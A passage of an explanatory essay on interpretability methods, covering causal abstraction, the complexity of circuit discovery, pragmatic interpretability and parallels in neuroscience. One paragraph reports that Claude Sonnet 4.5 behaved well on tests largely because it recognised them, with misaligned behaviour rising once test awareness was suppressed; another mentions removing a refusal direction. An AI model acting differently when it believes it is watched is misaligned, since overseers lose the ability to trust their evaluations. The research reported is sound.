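Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which amounts to rotating the axes. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues prove that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
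2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
3. Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the program's variables one of its own, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

They argue that these conditions are reasonable. The second, for example, almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some output layers can't produce every answer, but this seems rare in practice.

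The addition example suggests why the theorem holds. Every state still identifies its input, so the map can work like a codebook. It looks up the input 1, 2, 3 and labels the state "subtotal 3, remaining number 3". When the experimenter swaps in a subtotal of 9 from another run, the label becomes "subtotal 9, remaining number 3", and the right answer is now 12. The map can do this addition itself and translate the label into any state that makes the network output 12, such as its state on the input 4, 5, 3, so the swap succeeds.

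Because of the fifth condition, the theorem says nothing about untrained networks, which don't solve the task. The evidence about those comes from experiments.

In the first experiment, small networks received four items and had to output whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, programs that compute these comparisons fitted the first layers well but the third layer much less well. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the comparisons therefore depended on the type of map. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

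The second experiment tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The program had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Nonlinear maps matched the program perfectly to untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched the program to it almost perfectly from the start.

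The maps didn't fit every program. In the first experiment, a program that copied the first item and then computed the answer stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear map being too small, since the network's states did seem to contain the first item.

The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on new inputs. The maps for the untrained models worked on sentences outside their training data. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the score was low. The map had apparently been fitted to particular names rather than to anything general about their order.

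This affects how much evidence a good score from a flexible method provides. For example, nonlinear functions may have succeeded in the 2025 shared task because the model represents countries nonlinearly, or because the functions themselves supplied some of the missing information.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even with a fixed definition of a good circuit, finding the best one may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for MLPs, which are also part of every transformer. They asked how the time needed grows with network size for any method that must work on every possible MLP.

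One such problem is to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists think none exists. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs moves the problem into a class that they think is harder still. Similar results hold for finding small sets of neurons to ablate or patch.

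The search is still difficult if we limit it to shallow networks, accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest, or accept a method that gives the right answer only with high probability.

A less ambitious but achievable goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break the circuit, though it may also contain many that do nothing. One simple way is to ablate neurons in a fixed order until the behaviour fails, then restore the last one. The explanation the experimenter reports then depends on the order of the search. In the network with two switches, starting with the "only the first" and "only the second" neurons leaves the other pair, and vice versa.

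ACDC searches for connections in a similar way. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why such methods often find useful circuits that are nonetheless bigger than necessary, fail on new inputs or vary with the settings.

Testing whether a behaviour is overdetermined involves checking that it survives the removal of any set of neurons, up to a certain size, from a suspected group. This is intractable in general but manageable if the group is small. A group of 20 attention heads has about a million subsets, which an experimenter might be able to test, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

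These results all concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method can succeed on every network, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. But trained networks may be very different from the hardest ones, and training could produce regularities that make circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods so often disagree or fail.

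Problems that are hard in this sense can still be manageable in practice. Researchers can translate problems about circuits for a single input into the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. That problem is NP-complete too, but existing programs solve many large cases. The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit also doesn't affect whether a larger one is correct.

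### Narrower maps and harder tests

One reply to the mapping problem is to allow only simple maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training at roughly the same rate as the model's ability, as expected if the maps were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

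Allowing only linear maps could also hide real structure. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map could find the plane that contains a circle and swap the whole plane, but it would miss a variable that bends through activation space in a more complicated way. Researchers never settled the same argument about how complex a probe should be.

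Another reply is to test each explanation more strictly. Tests with new names exposed the codebook map in the Pythia experiment, as tests with swaps did the missing pathway in the network with two switches. Testing several variables at once, in contexts the experimenter didn't use to find the explanation, would rule out more candidates.

No such test can separate the three programs for addition, however, because they make the same prediction for any change to the three neurons. One could therefore accept all three and judge explanations only by whether they help people predict and control what the network does. By that standard, their different orders of addition are harmless as long as nobody claims that the network really follows one of them. But the two programs for the switches predict different results when someone alters a neuron, so anyone who wants to control the network has to know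 about both pathways.

### Understanding and usefulness

Researchers who want to reverse-engineer whole networks can accept most of these results and still think they can succeed. Geiger and colleagues argue that complete access to a network lets researchers test claims about it to the highest experimental standard. The counterexamples show that passing one test isn't enough, but better tests could still rule out many wrong explanations.

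Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, is less hopeful. The company's interpretability team had spent the previous year moving away from complete reverse engineering, partly because the results had disappointed it. The paper lists superposition as one obstacle and self-repair, which prevents causal interventions from giving clean information, as another. The team now measures progress by "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. It still regards ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several".

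Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it recognised that they were tests. When the researchers made a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more work to develop, did no better.

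This result didn't require a unique explanation of the model. But Google DeepMind also says that a core difficulty in such work is checking that the changed behaviour comes from suppressing test awareness and isn't a side effect of the intervention. A good score on the task isn't enough to show this, so a pragmatic researcher still needs some of the controls that reverse engineering requires, though only for the claim at hand.

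The team allows for this, since a proxy task can test understanding by checking a prediction. For example, if a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

Critics worry that understanding will suffer if researchers have to show a practical benefit. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability work then has to compete with methods that take fewer resources and never look inside the model, and that only work that scores well survives. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The 2026 studies of neurons and the J-lens show that the more ambitious work has also continued.

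The philosophers Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, defend interventions mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. High benchmark scores could come from memorised answers, and a probe may detect information the model never uses. They illustrate the problem with probes by imagining block letters that spell a word being thrown into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

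They count one quantity as a direct cause of another if some possible intervention on the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. This definition is broader than ablation, which tests only what happens when a component is missing. In the network with two switches, ablating the "only the first" neuron changes nothing, but forcing it on when both switches are off changes the answer from no to yes. All four neurons are causes by this definition, although ablating them one at a time identifies none of them.

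Millière and Buckner also set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern has to carry information about that thing, affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. The last condition may help with the mapping problem. A codebook map can assign an untrained model the correct order of names on every sentence, even when the model's answer is wrong. If nothing the model does could count as an error about the order, there is little reason to say the model represents the order.

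### The same doubts about brains

Much of this applies to brains too. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that working out a system's circuits, exactly or approximately, would remain intractable even if researchers overcame all the practical obstacles. The result bears on an old dispute in cognitive science over whether to study the mind through its physical parts or through its functions.

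The essay in The Transmitter argues that neuroscientists have been slower than machine-learning researchers to accept such limits. Neuroscientists usually conclude that neurons are responsible for a behaviour if stimulating or silencing them changes it, but work on artificial networks has shown that this inference can link a behaviour to the wrong part. They also often summarise the activity of many cells with a few patterns. In artificial networks, such summaries can describe the model well on familiar data but fail on new data.

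The essay argues against settling for prediction without causes. Its example is L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use a patient's headaches to predict that the drug is working. If the patient takes a painkiller, the headaches stop and the prediction fails, but the drug still works. A causal explanation has to predict correctly even after such interventions, and the essay adds that finding the mechanism also requires measuring and manipulating the parts. Neuroscientists can do far less of that than people who study language models, so a second pathway in a brain would be much harder to rule out.
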